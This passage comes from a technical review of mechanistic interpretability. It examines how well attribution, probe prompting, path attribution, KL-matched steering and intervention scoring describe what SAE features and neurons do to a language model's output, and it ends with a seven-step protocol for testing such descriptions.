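A profile covers five logits at one position in each prompt. If a neuron strongly affects the sixth most likely token, or a word the model writes two sentences later, the explainer gets no evidence of it. Someone could also trace from other positions, but would have to choose them beforehand.

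ADAG narrows the range further by keeping a neuron only if its attribution to the sum of the five logits is at least 0.5% of that sum. A neuron that adds 2 to the "Austin" logit and subtracts 2 from the "Texas" logit contributes nothing to the sum, so ADAG drops it, even though it changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 55. A neuron that adds 1 to every logit contributes 5 to the sum but changes no probabilities. Tracing the difference between two logits, as in the test on verbs, avoids both problems but requires knowing which two tokens matter.

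Each description also covers a whole cluster, which can contain dozens of neurons. If half of a cluster's neurons contribute 4 to a token and the rest contribute nothing, the average is 2, and all of them will be described as promoting the token. The ablations have the same limitation, because they remove the whole cluster. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) mentions work on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that uses subcircuits to describe what individual neurons do. The reported test of those descriptions was whether they predict strong activations.

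The most important restriction is the dataset. ADAG's clusters and labels for the Dallas circuit come from questions about state capitals, and a neuron that helps name capitals there could do something else in a recipe. Labels that sound general can be narrow even when the prompts vary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. The many features that had seemed to mean "say 'during'" each covered only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word.

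Tracing more prompts takes fairly little compute. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs, so most of the effort in producing a wider label goes into choosing prompts that would reveal a different role.

### Probe prompting

A person who doubts a label can write new prompts and see whether the feature behaves as expected. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, turn this into a procedure for graphs of Gemma-2-2B. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts, or probes, with similar structure but different content. The researchers record where each feature is most active in each probe, and fixed rules assign it one of four roles:

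- It always peaks on the same meaningful word, such as "Texas".
- It peaks on a small family of related words.
- It is active over much of the text, which suggests a relation or a general context.
- It peaks on words such as "is" or "the" just before a particular word, and sits in the later half of the network. The procedure labels it "say" plus that word.

One feature was labelled "say 'capital'" because in the probes it peaked on "is", "as" and "the", always just before "capital". In the original prompt about Dallas it peaked on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word.

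Probe prompting bases this label about a feature's output entirely on the feature's activation. It infers the feature's contribution from the word that comes next, whereas ADAG estimates how much a neuron contributes to each candidate token. A feature could be active before "capital" because the model is about to write that word, without doing anything to promote it. An advantage of probe prompting is that anyone can check which rule produced a label and change that rule.

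Birardi and Paulo test the labels by swapping entities. For example, on a prompt about Chicago, they would remove the features labelled with Illinois and its cities and amplify the corresponding ones from the Dallas prompt, to see whether the model answers "Austin". For comparison, they also swap random features from the same layers and, separately, the features with the highest influence in the graph, regardless of label. The next table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model wrote the intended answer.

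| Questions | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The labels clearly pick out features that matter for the intended answer, since equally influential features without the right labels rarely work. In the one available comparison, they did about as well as human labels, with 40 successes out of 49 against 38. But the test is lenient. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of features and counted the best one. They usually amplified the features 20-fold, and searched for a better strength if that failed. A success therefore shows that some strongly amplified combination produces the answer, but not that each feature promotes its word at normal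 strength. The results also depend heavily on the kind of question, as the rate for painters shows.

### Adding up effects along a path of strengths

The attributions in these graphs come from one point, the model's state on the prompt. Like the Jacobian methods, they can go wrong when a later component has a threshold or has already reached its limit. One remedy is to compute the gradient at many strengths between zero and the actual activation, and average:

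path attribution(v) = v · ∫₀¹ m′(αv) dα

Here m′(αv) is the rate at which the traced quantity changes when the component has a fraction α of its activation.

For the bracket feature in code, the gradient is 0 while the feature is below 0.5 and 4 above that. The average gradient is 2, which equals the effect of ablation. This holds in general, because adding up the small changes on the way from zero gives the whole change. Averaging also works for a feature that is off in a text, if the path runs from zero to a strength that the feature normally reaches. That path crosses neuron 1's threshold, so the average includes an effect that the gradient at zero would miss.

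For a single feature, ablation gives the same number in one run, but the path is more useful when many features share it. If the bracket feature and the code component rise from 0 to 1 together, neuron 1 turns on when they reach 0.75. Each then gets an attribution of 4 × 0.25 = 1, and together they add up to the 2 that token A gained. Ablating them separately credits each with the full 2.

A shared path also helps when either of two causes would be enough to produce the effect. In the earlier example of a neuron whose output is capped at 1, ablation and the gradient both gave each of the two input features an attribution of zero. When both features rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises until each feature reaches 0.5, so each gets an attribution of 0.5.

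In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a few steps. Arora and colleagues used ten in their work on neuron circuits, and the resulting circuits were worse in almost all comparisons than those from a single pass through the linear copy. They point to earlier findings that path-based gradients are noisy in deep models and take a lot of computation to calculate accurately. Their test depends on whether a method chooses the right neurons, so it does not show which method gives more accurate numbers for a neuron near a threshold.

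*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines a circuit whose response to the strength of an added vector is especially nonlinear. The researchers added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Some late-layer features, which the paper calls gates, promote the answer "No". The main gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the researchers add or subtract more of the vector. The gradient at zero strength is measured at this peak, so it captures almost none of the drop on either side.

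The paper develops a method called steering attribution, which divides the total effect of the injection's strength among individual features. For "bread", the resulting graph contains both food-related features and general ones, which feed a layer of "evidence carriers" that suppress the main gate. Ablation supports this, since the gate's activation roughly doubled when the researchers reset all the evidence carriers to their levels without an injection.

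Direct effects alone would have been a poor guide to which features matter here. When the researchers reset the 200 features that most directly promote "No" over "Yes" to their uninjected levels, the model's detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Doing the same to the 200 features that most directly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference. The description "promotes 'Yes'" is accurate about those features' direct effect, but they play no clear part in how the model reaches its answer.

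The evidence carriers, by contrast, number in the hundreds of thousands, and resetting the top-ranked ones lowered the detection rate only modestly. A single carrier has almost no effect on the answer. Describing it as "helps suppress the gate that makes the model answer 'No'" gives it a definite role in this task, which the researchers could check by measuring the gate instead of the output.

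## When an output description counts as correct

The description "promotes closing brackets" is hard to check, unlike "helps suppress the gate". It doesn't specify how strong the effect is or in what kind of text it occurs, so almost any positive result seems to support it.

### What a description has to predict

A description of a weak effect should give its direction and rough size. A description of an indirect effect should name the later component that carries it, so that the description predicts the effect will disappear when that component is held fixed. A description of a context-dependent effect must also predict where the effect is absent. For example, "closes brackets in the style of the surrounding text" predicts that ablating the feature makes one token less likely in code, another less likely in prose, and neither less likely in other kinds of text.

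*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) distinguishes three claims that short descriptions tend to merge. A set of features is sufficient if activating it improves the model's reasoning in one language, necessary if suppressing it harms reasoning in another, and specific if matched random features do not have the same effect. The terms also apply to single features. If two features each turn on a capped neuron, either one is sufficient to turn it on, and neither is necessary. The bracket feature in the toy model is necessary for closing a bracket in code, but at its natural strength it is not sufficient without the signal for code.

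Steering can show that a feature is sufficient to produce an output effect at the strength tested. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a controlled effect supports a causal claim about the manipulation, but explaining what the unmodified model does takes further evidence.

### Amplifying every feature to the same effect

In the three-way judge test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify each feature until the model's predictions have moved by a fixed amount. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for normal probabilities p and steered probabilities q is

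KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

The sum runs over all tokens, and the result is 0 if the predictions are identical. The target values are 0.25 and 0.5, averaged over a few open-ended prompts.

Fixing the divergence keeps the comparison from favouring the features that the experimenter pushed hardest. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a strong enough intervention makes the model produce the same output whatever the prompt, and that such an output is trivially easy to describe.

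But testing every feature at the same divergence hides how strong each one normally is. If a token has a probability of 10%, a feature that adds 2 to its logit raises the probability to 45%, with a divergence of 0.29. A test at 0.25 therefore uses close to the feature's natural strength. Another feature adds only 0.1, which raises the probability to 10.9%, with a divergence of about 0.0005. To reach 0.25, it has to add 1.87. If its effect grows in proportion to its activation, the experimenter must amplify it 19-fold, which makes the two features look equally strong to the judge.

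The description "promotes this token" could count as correct for both features. It is useful to someone who plans to steer with the weak feature, but it explains little about the feature's effect in ordinary text, where the feature never reaches the amplified strength. Amplifying the weak feature could also make the description fail. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that large interventions push activations away from those that occurred in training, until general damage to the output obscures the intended effect. KL divergence does not distinguish this damage from a clean shift towards one concept.

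Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried targets of 0.5 and 1 on 800 features. The scores were similar, but more of the text was degenerate, so they kept the lower targets. Those targets limit the damage for an average feature, but a weak feature may need so much amplification to reach even 0.25 that the text is damaged.

Searching for the strength that produces a fixed divergence can also make a correct description of a conditional feature look wrong. An opening such as "I think" contains no open bracket and is neither code nor prose in the toy model's sense. After such an opening, the bracket feature has no effect until it is strong enough to raise both closing tokens, so the search always picks a strength at which the condition no longer matters.

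Fixing the strength instead does not solve this if the chosen strength is high. For their output score, Arad and colleagues add ten times the activation of the most active feature on the prompt. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, use a more informative method: they fix a change in behaviour, a rise in how often the model refuses requests, and record the smallest strength that produces it. Features differed widely in the strength they needed, and some never produced the change within the range tested. A judge's score would mean more if researchers also reported how many times its usual activation each feature needed.

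### Testing only at natural strength

Researchers who only ablate features at their natural activations avoid these problems, but they have to find small effects among a lot of noise. Sampled text is the noisiest evidence. If a feature raises how often the model writes a word from 10% to 10.9%, they would need about 17,000 samples with the feature on and 17,000 with it off to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

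Reading the logits removes the randomness of sampling, but the effect still varies between contexts. If a feature adds 0.1 to a token's logit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across contexts, detecting the effect takes about 200 contexts, provided researchers already know which token to check. If they search Gemma-2's whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and the tokens vary independently, noise alone would produce a largest average of about 0.16 over those 200 contexts. Most of the tokens with the highest averages would be there by chance, and the token the feature really promotes would rank below them. Researchers therefore need to choose the tokens on one set of texts and measure the effect on another.

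The SAE's reconstruction error can also be larger than a weak effect. Like FEGA, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) keeps the error in both the edited and unedited runs. Paulo and colleagues instead add the error back to the edited vector in their ablation experiments.

Even a perfect measurement at natural strength can mislead, because ablating a feature shows little effect if another component compensates for its loss. A description that people will use both to explain the model and to steer it should include the feature's effects at natural and raised strengths, since the two measurements provide different information.

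### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring to test whether a description fits a feature's effect on the text that the model writes. For a description z, the score is

S = average over prompts of [log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text)]

Here p is the probability that another language model, the scorer (Llama-3.1 8B), assigns to the words of the description after reading the text. The scorer's prompt ends with an unfinished statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and the description completes it. If steering makes the description twice as likely on average, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Both texts continue the same prompt, so a description that only fits the prompt's topic gets a low score.

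For each feature, Paulo and colleagues take 40 passages in which it is active, spread evenly over five levels of activation. They make each passage into a prompt by cutting it at the first token where the feature is active. An explainer is given ten of these prompts, along with the tokens whose probability rises most under steering, and writes the description. For scoring, the model continues each of the other 30 prompts for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified from the last prompt token onwards. The researchers search for an amplification that brings the average KL divergence within about 10% of a target.

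This tests a conditional feature better than a neutral opening does, because each prompt ends where the feature is naturally active. But the method still amplifies weak features to a fixed divergence. The scorer's prompt also suits topics such as "fruits and vegetables" better than operations such as closing a bracket in the right style, which are awkward to describe as an amount of something.

Paulo and colleagues tested features from an SAE on Gemma 2 9B. At layer 32 of 42, descriptions of these features scored higher than descriptions of features with random directions, especially under stronger interventions. They also scored higher than descriptions shuffled between features. The score therefore measures something about the individual feature, not just how much steering disturbs the text.

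They then compared these results with fuzzing scores. Fuzzing tests an input description by having a model judge whether the marked tokens in a passage activate the feature. At layer 32, the two scores had a slight negative correlation. One feature made the model write words about reputation, but its inputs had no simple description.

Each feature had two descriptions, one written from its inputs and scored by fuzzing, the other written from its effects and scored by intervention. The correlation between the two scores suggests that features whose inputs are hard to describe tend to have effects that are somewhat easier to describe. It does not show that a good input description is a bad guide to a feature's effect, because testing that would require scoring the same description both ways.

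In early layers, intervention scores were close to zero and had little correlation with fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues think later layers scored higher because they are closer to the output. Steering early features still changed the output, since the search had given all features the same divergence. Either the effects had no short description, or the explainer and scorer missed it. ADAG's simulator predicts a cluster's contribution to each candidate token in a given prompt, so it could credit a description of an operation that intervention scoring would miss.

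### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

If a feature's input description also captured its effect, we might expect SAEs with better descriptions to steer better. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* with 90 SAEs. They trained 30 on a middle layer of each of three models, using five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity each.

Their interpretability score measures how accurately a judge model predicts which new texts activate each feature, given a description written from texts that activate it. Their steering score, taken from AxBench, combines ratings of whether the steered text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. For each feature, they chose the best of six steering strengths on five instructions and measured the steering score on five others.

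Kendall's tau between the two rankings of SAEs was 0.298 over all 4,005 pairs of SAEs. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The scores therefore agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Wang and colleagues suspected that features with little effect were obscuring the relationship, so they developed a way to select the effective ones. It uses the model's confidence in its most likely next token:

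change in confidence score = −log(highest probability when amplified) + log(highest probability normally)

If amplifying a feature lowers the highest probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the change is 0.69. They rank features by absolute change, test groups from the ranking, and, for each SAE, keep the group that steers best. The next table gives tau before and after this selection.

| SAEs compared | Before selection | After selection |
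|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.298 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.218 | −0.054 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.458 | 0.185 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.306 | 0.030 |
| About 50 active features per token | 0.543 | 0.249 |
| About 520 active features per token | −0.219 | −0.183 |

After selection, the overall figure is not significantly different from zero. The estimates for 520 active features are also uncertain, since each is based on a comparison of only 15 SAEs.

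Selection roughly doubled the steering scores, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, where selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score gave 0.233. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but this number is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. Their method's average scores for the three models are 13% to 41% higher than those from selecting by output score.

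These correlations compare whole SAEs. The interpretability score covers a sample of each SAE's features, while the steering score after selection covers only the chosen ones. Despite the drop in tau, well-described features may therefore still steer better than badly described ones in the same SAE. The selection method also does not test descriptions. A feature could rank near the top even if its only effect is to make the model less certain of whatever it was about to write.

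### Whether outputs can describe these features at all

Some features may have effects that no output description fits, however good the test. At least five positions exist on what a correct description could refer to, and only some have defenders in the literature.

The simplest view is that the tokens a feature promotes describe it. Arad and colleagues treat the top tokens in a feature's vocabulary projection as a faithful explanation of its role. Paulo and colleagues argue for describing some features by their effects, because an explainer only has to find a simple pattern in the output, even when the computation that activates the feature is too complex to summarise. They also expect causal evidence to hold up better on new kinds of text. Describing a feature by the tokens it promotes works for the "reputation" feature and for many others near the output. It fails for Arad and colleagues'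 "primary" feature, which detects its top tokens and makes the model write "school", and for features whose effects are diffuse.

Researchers could also describe a feature by its effect on the next component that reads it. None of the studies covered here proposes this as a general answer, but there is a reasonable case for it. Fewer layers lie between the feature and the measurement, so the effect varies less, and researchers can observe the component directly. "Turns on the neuron that closes brackets in code" remains accurate even if a later component cancels that neuron's effect. However, the component that reads the feature needs a description too, which may depend on yet another component, and so on. Thousands of components can also read the same feature, and choosing the one with the clearest label would give a neat description of only a small part of the feature's effect.

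A description could instead state an operation and its conditions, such as "supports copying the word that followed the earlier match". The argument for this, which also rests on reasoning, is that one sentence can cover an unlimited number of tokens and predict when nothing should happen, so it is easier to refute than a list. But someone who is free to choose the conditions can fit almost any set of results. If a feature promotes a word in seven prompts and suppresses it in three, some property will separate the three from the seven. The rule is meaningful only if it also holds for prompts that weren't used to choose it.

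Some features may only be describable as part of a group. If 20 features each add 0.1 to a logit, together they multiply the token's odds by 7.4, but removing one changes the odds by only about 10%. A single feature's effect might therefore be lost in noise even when the group's effect is clear. Steering with one feature doesn't isolate its effect either. Khan and colleagues point out that adding a feature's vector also pushes the model along every similar direction, in proportion to the cosine similarity, so the result may partly come from features with similar directions. The objection to group descriptions is that researchers choose which features to include. If they added an inactive feature to the 20, the group's effect would not change, but the inactive feature would receive the same description as the rest. According to Arad and colleagues, how features combine and interfere is an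 open problem.

The last position is that some of these features can be described only by their inputs. Arad and colleagues come close to this for early layers, where they see features mainly as detectors of input patterns, though they do not claim that the features' effects cannot be described. The evidence about inputs is better in early layers. A feature's activation does not depend on later layers, and Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing scores were lower only in the first few layers and roughly constant after that, while intervention scores stayed near zero throughout the early layers.

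An input description covers only when a feature is active, and two features could be active on the same words but have opposite effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a description should therefore cover both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. They compared input and output descriptions for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both of their tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was more general than the input one, and for 13% there was no clear relation. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

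These positions can all be right about different features, and more than one can be right about the same feature. The description "detects 'primary' and makes the model continue as if it had just read that word" combines an input with an operation. Whether it is correct depends on how well it predicts new cases.

### A test protocol

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, did much of what such a test needs. They looked for SAE features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models, then changed one feature at a time and measured the gap between the logits of the right answer and the strongest wrong one. They set each feature to zero, to its mean, and to one, two and four standard deviations above its natural value. They ran all of these tests on questions they had not used to choose the features, and repeated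 them with random features that were active on the same set of questions.

Features that were active on the question or the answer options changed the gap more than random features did and corrected more wrong answers, though corrections were rare. The direction of the effect could change when the researchers reworded the instructions or reordered the options, even though neither alters the meaning of the question. The description "pushes the model towards wrong answers" might therefore pass on one version of the prompt and fail on another.

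The following protocol adapts their design to written descriptions of single features.

1. Write down the prediction before testing. It should give the tokens affected, or a rule for finding them in any prompt, as well as the direction, the approximate size, the range of strengths, and the texts in which there should be no effect. For the bracket feature in code, the prediction would be that ablation lowers the logit of the bracket with a semicolon by about 2 and leaves the bracket with a full stop unchanged.

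2. Hold out whole families of prompts. If one wording of a question helps to produce the description, no other wording of it should appear in the test. The held-out prompts should cover weak and strong activations. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used up to ten of the strongest cases for each feature, so their results say less about weak ones.

3. Build prompts in pairs that differ only in the condition. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), which studies features for people's names, measures the effect of ablation only on prompts where the feature's name has the grammatical role in question. It also varies the place, the object and the sentence structure to see how reliably the feature activates. For the bracket feature, the same bracket could appear in code, in prose, and in a table that is neither. Some pairs should be near misses, such as prose about programming.

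4. Measure logits at several strengths, from zero through the natural activation to a few standard deviations above it. Report any test at a fixed KL divergence separately, together with the amplification it needed. In the toy model, the bracket feature raises the wrong closing token in code once its strength exceeds 1.5, so the description is accurate up to that point and should include the limit.

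5. Repeat every measurement with random features that are active at the same positions and change the residual stream by a similar amount. With 19 of them, a feature no different from the rest would have the largest effect only one time in 20. The edited and unedited runs should contain the same SAE error.

6. Test for absence as strictly as for presence. A result that is not significant could come from using too few prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logit change, 200 prompts would narrow the average to within about 0.07 either way. If that whole range is too small to matter, and no larger than what the random features produce, the prediction of no effect has passed.

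7. Give the description to a person or model who has not seen the results, and ask which tokens will change in each held-out prompt, and in which direction. Do the same with a description taken from another feature. If the other feature's description predicts the changes equally well, the original one has failed, however convincing it sounds.

A feature can fail the test for different reasons, which the measurements help to separate. If its effect at natural strength is no larger than that of the random features but is clear when amplified, the description should be limited to the feature's effect under steering. If the effect is clear at both strengths but the predicted tokens are wrong, the feature needs a different description. If neither strength shows an effect on the output, researchers can repeat the test, measuring a later feature's activation instead of the logits, or remove the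 feature together with its likely substitutes.
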